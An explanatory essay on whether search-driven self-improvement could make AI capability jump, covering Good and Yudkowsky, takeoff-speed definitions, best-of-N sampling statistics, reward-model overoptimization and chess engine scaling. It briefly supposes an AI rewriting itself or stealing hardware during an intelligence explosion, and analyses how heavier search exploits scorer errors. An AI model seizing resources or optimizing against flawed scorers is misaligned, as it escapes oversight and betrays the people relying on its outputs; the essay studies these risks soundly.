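# Why a search for better plans tends to find better plans, and whether AI capability can jump

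## The argument from search, and what counts as a sudden jump

A search, in the broad sense, is any process that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. Chess programs search through moves, engineers search through designs, and natural selection searches through genomes, though without intent. An argument dating back to the 1960s uses search to explain how artificial intelligence (AI) could suddenly become more capable. If searching harder produces better plans, and a search can also find better ways of searching, then a system that searches well might improve itself, perhaps quickly. Much of the difficulty in assessing this argument is that people use "sudden" to mean at least three different things.

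Suppose someone has six stops to make by car and wants to get home early. Each of the 720 possible orders is a plan, meaning a candidate course of action or design. In this sense, a move in a game, a program or a genome is also a plan. The route app's estimate of the driving time is the scorer, which ranks the plans. Search is comparing the orders and keeping the one with the shortest estimated time. The scorer may differ from what the driver wants. For example, if the app has no record that the bakery closes at noon, the top-ranked route may get there too late to buy bread. Capability is how well a person or a system performs a stated range of tasks, such as errands in any town, and it is always relative to some measure.

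### The argument in five steps

1. The best member of a set of plans never scores lower than the best member of a smaller set inside it.
2. So a system that examines more plans, or examines them more cleverly, finds higher-scoring ones.
3. Much of capability consists in finding high-scoring plans.
4. A method of searching is itself a plan, so a system that searches well can search for a better way to search.
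5. Gains in search may therefore feed on themselves, and capability may rise suddenly.

Step 1 is close to a tautology. A driver who compares ten routes and then ten more can still choose the best of the first ten, so the best score found so far can't fall. This holds for any scoring method, even a bad one, as long as it always gives the same plan the same score. But the best score may not rise, because the ten extra routes may all be worse.

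Step 2 needs a premise about returns to search, meaning how much the best result improves when the effort spent on searching is multiplied. There have to be better plans left to find, and the search has to be able to reach them with the effort available. "More cleverly" needs a separate defence, because step 1 covers only a searcher who looks at everything the other one looked at and more. A driver who considers only routes that keep neighbouring stops together may look at thirty of the 720 possible orders, and the best route isn't logically guaranteed to be among them. Clever search usually does better in practice, but that depends on how the roads and towns are laid out.

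Step 3 adds a sound scorer because a longer search with a bad score only finds the breadless route more reliably, which does not make anyone more capable. The phrase "much of" also matters, since a plan can depend on facts that comparing plans cannot supply, such as whether a road is open this morning.

Step 4 adds reinvestment. The rule about neighbouring stops is a discovery about searching, and the driver can use it again next Saturday. But the driver cannot use the time saved to grow a larger brain or rewire the existing one. An AI system might be able to make similar improvements to its own software and hardware, and the argument requires this to be both possible and worthwhile.

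Step 5, which gives the argument its force, does not follow from the other four. A feedback loop can be weak, or it can be strong but smooth. The argument for a jump needs a further premise, that some single step in the loop is very large.

### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's k

The British statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward at least twice. Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, imagined first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton with "a further small percentage increase in cost". People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow. The better-known version is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First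 Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The lizard passage explicitly guesses at the returns, which the argument needs: reaching the level of a baby would take vast resources, but getting from a baby to Newton would take few. The more famous later version has only the word "unquestionably" in place of that guess. A machine that outdoes every human designer can, by definition, design a better machine than humans can. But the explosion depends on how much better the machine's successor is than the machine itself, which the definition doesn't settle. The philosopher David Chalmers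 later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about this quantity and ties it to search. He defines optimisation power as the ability to steer the future into outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer the board into positions it counted as wins, even while Garry Kasparov was steering the other way. Evolution produces strings of DNA that replicate far better than random strings would. Both processes hit a narrow target in a search space, and the target gets narrower as the required rank rises. Of the 720 errand routes, for example, 72 are in the best tenth and seven in the best hundredth. Yudkowsky defines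 intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimisation. Humans are more cross-domain than bees, which build hives, or beavers, which build dams, because a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across domains, but human engineering is more efficient because it takes much less time.

This definition fits the five steps closely, with the preference ordering as the scorer, but it is less useful for measurement. Yudkowsky concedes that the narrowness of the target a search hits does not correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history, and he uses a different number for the growth question.

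That number comes from nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi ran the first man-made critical reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Its course depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the return on reinvested cognition, meaning how much further improvement an improvement in thinking makes possible, and describes three cases.

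With k below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". People can build an AI on the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have gone, and a million copies achieve only a little more than one. With k slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially as clever people reinvest what they discover, and AI gradually raises the growth rate without any one system mattering much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had debated the question in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each new technology gives inventors a place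 to start on the next. With k well above 1, the result is an "intelligence explosion", in which a system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more hardware, and uses the resulting intelligence to do it again. Yudkowsky treats the three as points on a spectrum that reduces several independent quantities to one.

One of those quantities is delay. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for a person to watch the instruments and stop it, as Fermi did after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 on their own, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.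 An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each gain would improve much more slowly than one that can edit its own code, even if each round of improvement is worth the same to both.

### The objection from vast search spaces

Yudkowsky himself sets out a serious argument that AI self-improvement would fizzle rather than explode. Most search spaces are exponentially large, and the easy finds run out early. So an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets back something like log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on, in a sequence that levels off almost at once. With base-10 logarithms and a million units of work, the first return is 6, and reinvesting those 6 units raises the next return only to about 6.000003.

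The errands example shows where the logarithm comes from. Six stops have 720 possible orders, and twelve have about 479 million. A computer that tries every order would need to be about 665,000 times faster to handle twelve stops in the time it now takes for six.

But nobody plans twelve errands that way. The calculation assumes that the search method stays the same while the effort increases, whereas step 4 is about changing the method. A driver who keeps neighbouring stops together can find a decent route through twelve stops without checking anywhere near 479 million orders. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because there are also a vast number of possible search methods, and good ones may also get harder to find. We can't work out by logic alone which effect is stronger.

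Yudkowsky therefore looks at the historical record, which is mixed. The computing power of Intel's chips grew exponentially, and faster than the company's rising spending on research and factories, which is much better than a logarithmic return. Science as a whole seems to have done worse. The number of papers grows exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive, though he allows that later science may just be harder. He concludes that these examples don't give us a single law of returns, and that picking one historical curve to represent AI proves nothing, because we need to ask what gave each curve its shape. That seems right, and it rules out a quick verdict in either direction, including Good's claim that there would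 "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

### Three claims that go by the name of a sudden jump

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, though usage varies. The research group AI Impacts describes taking off as going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for whether this has happened are generally ambiguous. Someone who predicts a "sudden" takeoff may be making any of three claims.

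The first is that there will be a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in all areas) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. By this measure, chess programs had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007.

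The yardstick is good because it makes "jump" a matter of degree, but, as AI Impacts acknowledges, it requires judgement about how to extend the earlier trend. Suppose a score has gone 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then rises to 64. That rise is three years of progress if we extend the trend by doubling, but fourteen if we extend it by adding 4 a year, the most recent increase. The definition also excludes a measure's first rise above zero, because otherwise the first copy of every new invention would count as an infinite jump in the number of copies.

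The second claim is that growth will be continuous but fast. Yudkowsky has a deliberately naive example. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then start running on the computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9, then 4.5, and the series reaches infinity after 36 months. He does not believe the numbers, and physical limits would intervene long before the end. Still, no step in the series breaks the pattern of the steps before it. AI Impacts accepts the consequence: a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, though if growth sped up enough it would feel much like one to the people living through it. (The group also observes that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, and it wants a reason to think this one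 exceptional.)

The third claim is about how long a takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration alone. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration is independent of whether progress is smooth or sudden. The chess jump of 2007 was a discontinuity, but no takeoff followed from it. Smooth growth can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a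 further year. Some people had been calling that sort of forecast "slow takeoff", but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale and very quick in ordinary terms.

Steps 1 to 4 support the second claim if the returns are good enough, and the third if the delays are short. The first claim needs an extra premise, and AI Impacts finds two candidates unpersuasive. One is that intelligence rests on a single simple insight, so whoever finds it gains a great deal at once. But inventors have found many simple things before, and large discontinuities have still been rare. The other is that software is easy to copy, so one good system soon becomes many. But a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that was already running everywhere, so copying amplifies a jump rather than causing it. AI Impacts has seen no convincing reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low rate for technology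 in general, though it regards the question as open.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed a definition of "slow" that doesn't require measuring intelligence. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. A parallel version uses eight years and two years. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. It counts as slow because a period of very fast growth comes before the even faster growth.

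*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test. If AI is a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative, technical progress may be slow while output shoots up with little warning. A reply on the post's LessWrong copy works through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI goes from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which roughly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output brings the increase past a full doubling. Takeoff therefore counts as slow.

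The result depends on the assumption that AI output triples each year. If it grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, AI added 12.5% to the economy, so the test's result is "fast". AI output grows exponentially in both cases, without a jump. Christiano's test therefore measures how steeply AI's share of the economy rises, which depends on how fast firms and governments adopt the systems as well as on how capable the systems are.

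## Drawing many answers and keeping the best

In the simplest kind of search, no candidate depends on any other. Suppose the driver with six stops writes each of the 720 routes on a slip of paper, draws slips from a hat, putting each one back, and keeps the route with the shortest estimated time. A search that builds on its earlier finds can do much better, but this one is a good baseline because we can calculate exactly how much extra draws help, and because people use the same method to get better answers from language models.

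As the driver draws more slips, the best score rises at a rate that depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly high-scoring slips become rare.

### How the best of n grows

As a rule of thumb, the best of n draws is near the value that a single draw has a 1 in n chance of exceeding. For a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the chance of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the best of n grows like √(2 ln n). For an exponential distribution with mean 1, that chance is e^(−x), and the best grows like ln n. For a Pareto distribution, it is x^(−α), which falls much more slowly, and the best grows like n^(1/α). The table gives the expected best for each, with α = 2 for the Pareto. It also includes a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit.

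| Distribution of one draw | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Effect of ten times as many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 | Removes about nine tenths of the remaining gap |
| Standard normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | Adds less each time |
| Exponential | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | Adds about 2.3 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 | Multiplies by about 3.2 |

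With the Pareto tail, each doubling of n multiplies the expected best by a constant factor, here about 1.41. With the normal tail, going from 10 to 100 draws adds 0.97 to the expected best, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73, although the second step takes ten times as many extra draws. These cases represent many other distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) relies on a classical theorem that the largest of many draws, once suitably rescaled, follows one of only three limiting distributions: one for light tails such as the normal and the exponential, one for heavy tails such as the Pareto, and one for quantities with an upper limit.

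The tail also depends on how we measure value. If the value of a plan follows a Pareto distribution, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution. So the same search, finding the same plans, can show explosive returns on one scale and steady returns on another.

### Records, and how large they are

A record is a draw that beats all the earlier ones. For any distribution without ties, the nth draw is a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them. A thousand draws therefore produce 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 records on average, which is about 7.49.

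The expected best of 1,000 exponential draws is also 7.49, because an exponential draw that beats the old record does so by 1 on average, whether that record was 2 or 5. On average, then, 7.49 records take the best to 7.49. With a normal tail, the gains shrink as the record rises. A draw that beats 1 does so by 0.53 on average, but a draw that beats 3 does so by only 0.28. With the Pareto tail, the gains grow, because a draw that beats the old record is on average twice as high as that record.

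Records also become rarer. After n draws, there is a 50% chance that the next n will contain no new record. At a constant rate of drawing, the waits between records grow longer, and with a Pareto tail the improvements grow larger too. A graph of the best result so far could easily look like a series of jumps.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. By that measure, the tail matters much less than the graph suggests. Suppose the current record is at the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds. By definition, one in ten of the draws that beat it will reach the level that only one draw in 10,000 exceeds, which would normally take about ten times as much search. One record in 1,000 will reach a level that would normally take about a thousand times as much. These odds are the same for the normal, exponential and Pareto distributions. If the total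 number of draws doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, so only about one record in a thousand will represent ten years of progress. A heavy tail makes the steps bigger, but it also makes the ordinary trend steeper, so it produces more jumps only if someone extends the earlier trend with the wrong curve.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Step 2 of the argument from search also covers a system that searches more cleverly. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known theorem in 1997 that seems to rule this out. In the version given by *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible function from one finite set to another, with each function weighted equally. The function here is the scorer. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) points out that the proof also assumes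 a search never visits the same candidate twice.

If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scorers. A method that checks one candidate finds a 1 under four of the eight, a method that checks two finds a 1 under six, and a method that checks all three finds a 1 under seven. These counts are the same whichever candidates the method checks, and in whatever order. Choosing the second candidate based on the first score doesn't help either, because across all eight scorers the first score carries no information about the second. The theorem rules out one method beating another on average over all problems when both check the same number of candidates, but drawing more candidates can still help.

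The equal weighting is also a poor match for the problems people face. For the driver, it would mean swapping two neighbouring stops typically changes the driving time as much as reshuffling the whole route. On real roads the swap usually changes it less, which is why the rule about keeping neighbouring stops together works. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which the result holds for other weightings, and concludes that we can't expect them to be met. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the result holds only in a few extreme cases.

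So the theorem sets no practical limit on clever search, but it does show that a method's advantage has to come from matching the structure of some class of problems. A system with the efficient cross-domain optimisation that Yudkowsky calls intelligence would have to exploit structure that real problems share, and the theorem doesn't establish how much shared structure there is.

### Repeated sampling from language models

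A language model writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from probabilities that it computes. The same question can therefore produce a different answer every time, and someone can draw many answers and keep the best. (Letting the model write one long chain of reasoning is another way to spend more computing power on a question.)

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% with 100 attempts, 63.2% with 1,000 and more than 99.99% with 10,000. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

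In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, on five sets of tasks: two of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming and one of real software faults (SWE-bench Lite). They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem, or 250 for the software faults, where each attempt costs more. The models are long out of date, but the gains were large. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. A very small model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems with 10,000 attempts. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per fault with a cheap model solved 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

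But none of the Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. Extra draws don't help if p is zero or close enough to it.

Coverage generally rose smoothly with the number of attempts. For many models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly constant amount. Brown and colleagues also noticed that models of the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic scale. Using a better model in a family therefore raised coverage about as much as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

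This smoothness is surprising at first, because the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, coverage would rise quickly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the data that Brown and colleagues released. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

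Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give the general explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On each problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with k, as the formula predicts, and they confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The average failure rate across problems instead follows a power law, k^(−b), because a few problems have tiny values of p and stay unsolved long after the rest. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the failure rate is already down to 0.2% after 9 attempts.

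Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, there is a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The returns to repeated sampling therefore depend on the mix of problems as well as the model. They also used the result for forecasting. In tests on artificial data, estimating the distribution of p first gave an exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly.

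Further training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a checker rewards correct answers, and compares success at one attempt with coverage at 256. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 26% to 45%, while coverage at 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Whether that model has become more capable depends on how many attempts its users can make.

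### Finding the right answer in the pile

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct. A proof checker can identify a correct formal proof, but most other work needs another way to choose an answer. The usual automatic method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer or which are correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits an early form to Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to mathematics problems and trained a second model to rank them.

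Choosing a correct answer was much harder than generating one. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 answers per mathematics problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried choosing answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model, but the biggest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting is expected to stall, because a rare correct answer can't change which answer is most common. The reward model could in principle have picked out the rare correct answers, but it usually didn't.

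Newer results show the same early flattening, though not everywhere. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 collections of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve was within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth answer. This is partly because the chosen answer changes only when a new one sets a record for the score, which happens six or seven times on average in 1,000 draws, at ever longer intervals. Accuracy kept rising for longer in *StarOR* (2026), on problems where a model must turn a description into an optimisation program. Choosing by agreement among the programs' results gave 12.45% accuracy with 2 samples and twice that, 24.90%, with 32, which took about 16 times as much generated text.

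The gain from best-of-N varies between models but is fairly predictable. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, used four statistics from one round of sampling to rank models by how much they would gain. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by measured gain.

Suppose a scorer only passes or fails answers, and the system submits a random answer from among those that pass, as Iyengar assumes. The chance of submitting a correct answer after N draws is then exactly (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the chance that a single answer is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. As N grows, this levels off at a/s. For example, if one answer in ten is correct, and the scorer passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 9% of all answers are correct and pass, and another 9%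 are wrong and pass, so the ceiling is 50%. Ten draws give a 43% chance of submitting a correct answer, and even 100 draws can't raise it above 50%, although they almost always include a correct answer.

Checking every answer several times doesn't help if the checks all miss the same errors. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language models acting as graders. Taking the majority of nine gradings instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, but it added 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 64 answers to choose from.

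Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer programs. They drew at least 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark, kept those that passed its original tests and then ran much more thorough tests on them. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. As a result, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In Iyengar's figures for the same tasks, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with about 1.5% of those from the weak model Vicuna-7B. These findings are compatible because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs that they still make up a larger share of what passes.

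Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs that pass the tests. With that harm included, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. Problems that need many attempts are usually hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to have passed by luck.

### When a better score is not a better plan

Many scorers give a number rather than a pass or a fail. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score among 1,000 plans averages √2 × 3.24, or 4.58. On average, half of any score is value and half is error, so the true value of the chosen plan averages 2.29. With a perfect scorer, the chosen plan's value would average 3.24, and fewer than 60 draws would be enough to reach an average of 2.29.

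This is wasteful, but the search still works. The true value of the chosen plan is 1.09 after 10 draws, 1.77 after 100 and 2.29 after 1,000, so plans with better scores do tend to be better. But the chosen plan's score is about twice its true value.

The result is very different when the error has a heavy tail. If the true values are still normal but the errors follow the Pareto distribution from the table, the top score among 1,000 plans averages about 56, and nearly all of that is error. The true value of the chosen plan averages about 0.28 with 100 draws and about 0.08 with 1,000. More search makes the outcome worse, and eventually it is no better than picking a plan at random. In the errands example, the route app might occasionally lose a road segment and report a trip as far too short. The more routes the driver checks, the more likely the winner is one of those mistakes.

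*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, gives the statistical reason. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. If only the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, the extreme value is an error. If only the true values do, the top-scored plan will usually be excellent, and the scorer's errors hardly matter. So we can't tell whether a longer search will help just from knowing that the scorer is right on average, or even nearly always.

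Yano and colleagues tested a related effect on real reward models. They modelled the scores of correct and wrong answers to a problem as two normal distributions. A search succeeds if the highest-scoring answer is correct. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of draws, n, and then falls towards zero. The top correct score and the top wrong score are equal at around n = exp(d²/(2s²)), where d is the gap between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With s = 0.5, that happens at about 7 draws if d = 1 and about 3,000 if d = 2.

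Yano and colleagues then scored the 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, again using the data of Brown and colleagues. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, the pattern that makes accuracy fall in long searches. They estimated from the scores alone when accuracy would start to fall, and stopped sampling there. This raised accuracy on the problems where best-of-N had been getting worse, and used fewer samples.

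The gap between score and value is hard to study with human preferences, because asking people about millions of answers would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model in place of the human and trained a second, proxy reward model on its labels. Selecting answers by the proxy's score raised the gold score at first, but lowered it with enough selection. The same happened when reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n.

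Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a proxy can support. They measured the amount of selection by K, the distance between the chosen answers and the model's usual ones, which for best-of-N is close to ln N − 1 when N is large. For normally distributed true values, they derived that the achievable gain grows like the smaller of √K and √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The √K term is essentially the √(ln N) growth of the best of N normal draws, and the √(ln M) term is the limit set by the proxy's training data.

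Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then used the proxies to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best gold score that each proxy could reach rose with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this curve fitted the results much better than a straight line or √M did. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The formula also implies that the number of answers worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so someone who wants to draw a thousand times as many answers may need a thousand times as much evidence about what they want.

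## Chess and Go programs

Board games are a good test of the argument from search, because the rules determine who has won and anyone can make a program search harder by giving it more time or a faster computer. The candidates also depend on each other, unlike slips drawn from a hat, because a move is only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply.

### How a program searches a game tree

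A chess program lists its legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each move, then its own answers to each reply. The resulting positions form a tree, which soon becomes too large to follow to the end of the game. So the program stops after a certain number of half-moves (single turns by one player) and scores the positions there. Traditional programs score a position by counting pieces and judging such things as king safety and control of the centre.

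The program then works backwards. If it is the opponent's turn in a position, that position gets the lowest score among the positions the opponent can move to, because a good opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. If it is the program's turn, the position gets the highest score among the positions the program can move to. This procedure, known as minimax, eventually scores every move the program could make now, and the program plays the one with the highest score.

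A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move further takes about 35 times as much work. Six half-moves lead to about 1.84 billion final positions. According to *Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024), a program that examined a million positions a second at tournament speed would search only 5 or 6 half-moves deep this way, and grandmaster-level play requires looking significantly further ahead.

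Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions a program must examine without changing the result of the search. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it one pawn ahead after the best reply. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it two pawns behind. The opponent could choose that reply or a stronger one, so B is worse than A, and the program can skip the other 34 replies. It skips the most when it examines the strongest moves first. With ideal ordering, a search of six half-moves needs about 86,000 final positions, and each extra half-move multiplies that number by about 6 on average (the square root of 35).

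Alpha-beta pruning always finds the same score as the full search, a guarantee that clever search methods usually lack. Modern programs give up that guarantee to search deeper. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how Stockfish 14 skips some moves altogether and searches unpromising ones to a lower depth. These methods also rely on the structure of the game. *Research Re: search & Re-search* notes that deeper minimax search doesn't work very well unless a position's value is strongly correlated with the values of the positions that follow it.

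### How much strength extra search buys

Elo ratings measure how well chess players and programs play. A player rated D points above the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points means scoring about 76%, and 400 points means about 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, wherever they are on the scale.

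In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher, or about 73 points per doubling. The designers of Deep Blue had planned on a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. If searching one half-move deeper takes six times as much computation, 242 points per tenfold increase comes to nearly 190 points per half-move. For Go programs, the gain was 246 points per tenfold increase.

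Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings, but later programs also used better methods, so some of that 88% is probably due to the methods. A cleaner test varies the amount of search and keeps the program the same. Braun (2026) did this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, with a program that uses a small neural network to guide its search.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
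|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The gain clearly falls as the search grows, but each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, so the difference between the last two gains is unclear. The two largest searches also explored several lines in parallel, without waiting for the results of one before starting another, which can weaken play somewhat.

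### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The best programs' Elo ratings had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. Felten supposed that machine design might follow a similar pattern, with a machine's intelligence, I, improving at a rate proportional to log(I). Intelligence at time T then grows like T log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. Between 100 and 1,000 units of time, it grows about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know, and he concluded that Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified.

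Yudkowsky had cited the same pattern five years earlier, writing that exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program a linear increase in search depth, and apparently in Elo. But he also compared two different programs. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second. About a decade later, Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary processor that performed 2.4 billion. The later program was rated about 500 points higher with about a fifth of the computing power.

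The comparison overstates Rybka's advantage, because Deep Blue also had 480 specialised chess processors, whose work is probably not included in a count of floating-point operations. The conclusion still seems right. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer.

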